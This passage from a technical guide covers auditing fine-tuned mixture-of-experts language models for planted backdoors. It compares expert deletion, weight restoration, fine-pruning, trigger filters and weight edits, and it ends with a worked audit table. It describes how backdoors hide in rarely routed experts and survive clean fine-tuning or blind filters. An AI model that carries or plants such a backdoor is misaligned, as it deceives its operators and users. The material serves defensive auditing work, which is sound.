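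Deletion did so much damage partly because the threshold was high. Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts, so the average expert handles 25% of tokens, and the defence deleted every expert that handled less than that. The threshold for OLMoE was also the average. These results are a reason not to delete many experts at once, but they don't show how much damage deleting two or three would do.

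An expert that is idle on one task can be essential on another. In a further test on OLMoE, *BadMoE* used two experts that ranked 55th and 35th of 64 on general instructions but first and second on summarising conversations. Zeng and colleagues found that different experts mattered even for two general collections of text, encyclopedia articles and web pages. Their pruning method protects the most important experts for each collection separately. Averaged over six common tests, it preserved more accuracy than three alternatives at every level of pruning. An auditor should likewise keep an expert that matters for any intended use, even if its average use is low.

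Jha's coding-only deletion of half of Qwen3.6's experts left the HumanEval+ score intact but raised perplexity by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat. It also harmed coding performance in a way that HumanEval+ didn't detect, since the score on MBPP+, a second set of Python problems, fell from 77.2% to 72.8%.

Perplexity is also an unreliable check on the damage. After losing a random half of its experts, the model predicted code better than the original, with a perplexity of 4.82 against 5.38, but solved only 31% of the HumanEval+ problems. The evaluator should measure the drop in performance on complete tasks, including ones outside the original test set.

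If a trusted base model is available, restoring a flagged expert's weights from it is usually better than deleting the expert, because only what fine-tuning added to that expert is lost. Restoring the two altered experts stopped the *BadMoE* backdoor on all 200 triggered inputs in each of three models. On Mixtral, comparing the weights with the base model's also helped locate the two experts, because they had changed the most. But harmless fine-tuning changed experts by about the same amount, so the size of a change can't establish whether it was malicious.

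### Fine-pruning and its limits

The idea of removing parts that stay idle on clean data goes back to *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which studied backdoored networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Its defence ran clean inputs through a network, recorded each neuron's average output in one late layer, and deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy fell too far.

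Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on all inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, so removing them weakened the attack without reducing accuracy. The last ones were used for ordinary inputs, and accuracy began to fall. When accuracy was allowed to fall by 4%, the attack success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell where the second phase ends. The attack success rates dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

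Pruning alone failed against an attacker who expected it and made the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary inputs, so Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a short period of training on clean data after pruning. Clean training alone can miss a backdoor because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. On the original digit network, the attack's success rate was 43.5% after clean training alone and 2% after pruning followed by training. The combination also reduced the success rate to 0% on the digit network designed to survive pruning, but only to 29% to 37% on the traffic-sign networks. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that it will stop other attacks.

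For the same reason, clean training can't repair an unread input row in an untied model unless the training text contains its token.

### Filters and weight edits

If the audit points to a token rather than a removable component, the operator can block the token. Khilar compared two defenses that use a recovered trigger token on six small backdoored models. A filter deleted the token from the prompt, and an edit changed the weight matrices so that they ignored the direction of the token's vector.

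| Repair | Average attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | not reported |
| Weight edit | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Input filter | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Most of the remaining attack success came from one model, whose trigger was "Violet ledger:". The filter deleted "ledger" and left attack success at 0.23, presumably because the rest of the phrase still had some effect. The edit left it at 0.59. The filter takes one line of code but has to run everywhere the model does, whereas the edit is part of the weights. The accuracy figures also make the filter look better than it is, because the test questions didn't need the deleted words. In an accounting product, deleting "ledger" would spoil many requests. Splitting the word into smaller tokens might avoid that, but nobody has tested whether this would disarm such a trigger.

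Khilar fine-tuned a separate set of 17 backdoored models on clean data for one epoch each, and the attack success rate stayed at 0.99. These backdoors were in weights that ordinary questions also use, so idle neurons are not the obvious explanation. The models already answered most clean questions correctly, so fine-tuning probably had little error to correct.

The automatic weight edit reduced the average to 0.14 on the same 17 models, but it depends on having the right token. For one model, the method picked "capital", a word that appears in nearly every question of the task. The averages imply that after the edit, this model got almost every ordinary question wrong while its backdoor kept working. An auditor should test an edited model on ordinary tasks before releasing it.

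Filters designed without knowledge of the trigger do worse. One, which deletes words that make a text look unusual, left the *BadMoE* attack on Mixtral at 96% and lowered the rated helpfulness of ordinary answers from 5.9 to 5.1 out of 10.

### Why no repair comes with a certificate

After years of competitions, Reese and colleagues concluded that current methods can't guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor. They score a repair of a backdoored classifier by its fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack it removed by the share of accuracy it kept:

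$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and ACC the accuracy on clean inputs. In one round with image classifiers, pruning weights scored 0.52 and rejecting suspicious inputs scored 0.79.

A single score can hide the tradeoff between stopping an attack and preserving accuracy. When accuracy is measured on product classification, deletion and bypass both score 0.62 on Mixtral. Bypass leaves nearly a fifth of the attack working, while deletion lowers accuracy by another ten points. An operator whose model controls payments might prefer deletion, and one who runs a writing assistant might prefer bypass.

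The attack success rate covers only the known trigger. If the model has two triggers and the audit recovered only one, the second may still work even when the score on the first is perfect. Reese and colleagues recommend combining an input filter with a correction to the model, so that one may catch what the other misses.

Removing an unread row certainly deletes its content, but it doesn't prove that the whole model is safe, since a backdoor may also use shared layers.

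### Targeted tests

Some flagged parameters are too useful to remove, so the evaluator has to test them. For a token, this means placing it in many prompts and comparing the suspect's next-token probabilities with the base model's. With $p_b$ for the base and $p_s$ for the suspect, a standard measure of the difference on input $x$ is

$$D(x)=\sum_v p_b(v\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_b(v\mid x)}{p_s(v\mid x)}.$$

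Any fine-tune makes $D$ larger than zero, so the evaluator needs controls, such as 99 other tokens of similar frequency placed in the same prompts. If fine-tuning didn't treat the flagged token specially, it has a 1% chance of showing the largest average difference of the 100. With 20 flagged tokens, each with its own controls, the chance that at least one shows the largest difference by chance is about 18%, so the evaluator should retest a single hit with new prompts.

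The prompts must also give the behaviour a chance to appear. Khilar's models agree with a wrong answer only if the user suggests one, and Bulut's models redirect web requests only when writing code that makes such requests. Adding the flagged token to small talk would probably not reveal either behaviour. Evaluators would do better to add it to their existing safety tests and to tasks that resemble the product's real use.

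To test an expert, the evaluator can log routing on varied text, collect the passages that select the expert most often, and build tests from them. This is a reasonable way to find ordinary faults, but for a particular subject, such as hazardous biology, the evaluator should run a test on that subject with and without the expert, as Jin and colleagues did. A large drop in the score without the expert shows that it contributes to the capability, but a small drop doesn't show that the rest of the model lacks the capability.

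Such tests are poor at finding backdoors, because an altered expert can run without producing the planted response. *BadMoE* forced the router to select the altered experts on 200 clean inputs per model, and none produced the planted response. A broader check of three backdoored models used 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages, and the planted response appeared once across all three.

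For flagged positions, the evaluator can fill the context and use the long-text tests described earlier.

### A worked audit record

The last option is to accept the parameter and report it. This is reasonable when its weights match a trusted base model, or when removing it would harm users more than the remaining risk justifies. The report should state what remains uncertain, so that later readers don't assume the parameter passed a test.

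Suppose a fine-tuned chat model is used in a text-only product in English. The model has two separate token tables of 128,256 rows each, 5,120 routed experts, an image encoder and rotary positions. The evaluation contained two million tokens, and its longest text was 8,192 tokens long. The auditor has a trusted copy of the base model.

| Component | Coverage | Evidence of training | Finding | Action | Remaining doubt |
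|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 ordinary input rows | 40,000 read (31%) | trained in the base | all 88,000 unread rows match the base | accept and report | what the base learned about these tokens |
| 256 reserved input rows | 6 read | 249 unread rows look untrained; one is 10% longer | the long row differs from the base and has no documented use | restore the base's row; all test outputs identical | who changed it, and why |
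| 5,120 routed experts | 5,118 read | trained in the base | one unread expert matches the base; the other has changed | restore the changed expert; all test outputs identical | 60 other experts ran fewer than 100 times |
| Shared layers | all read | changed throughout by fine-tuning | one rare word scores far above its normal range | test it against 99 control words, with no unusual result; filter it anyway | the trigger may need other words or another task |
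| Image encoder | none read | trained in the base | the product doesn't need it | leave it out at launch | returns if anyone enables images |
| Positions beyond 8,192 | none tested | no separate parameters | untested lengths | lower the limit from 65,536 to 8,192 | untested content within the limit |

The auditor should keep an untouched copy of the files along with the record, since a repair destroys evidence that later investigators may need.

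The reserved row is the most serious entry, even though it can be restored exactly. Somebody changed a row with no documented purpose, and restoring it doesn't explain why. Until the supplier explains the change, the auditor should be more suspicious of the supplier's other statements about the model, including its training records.
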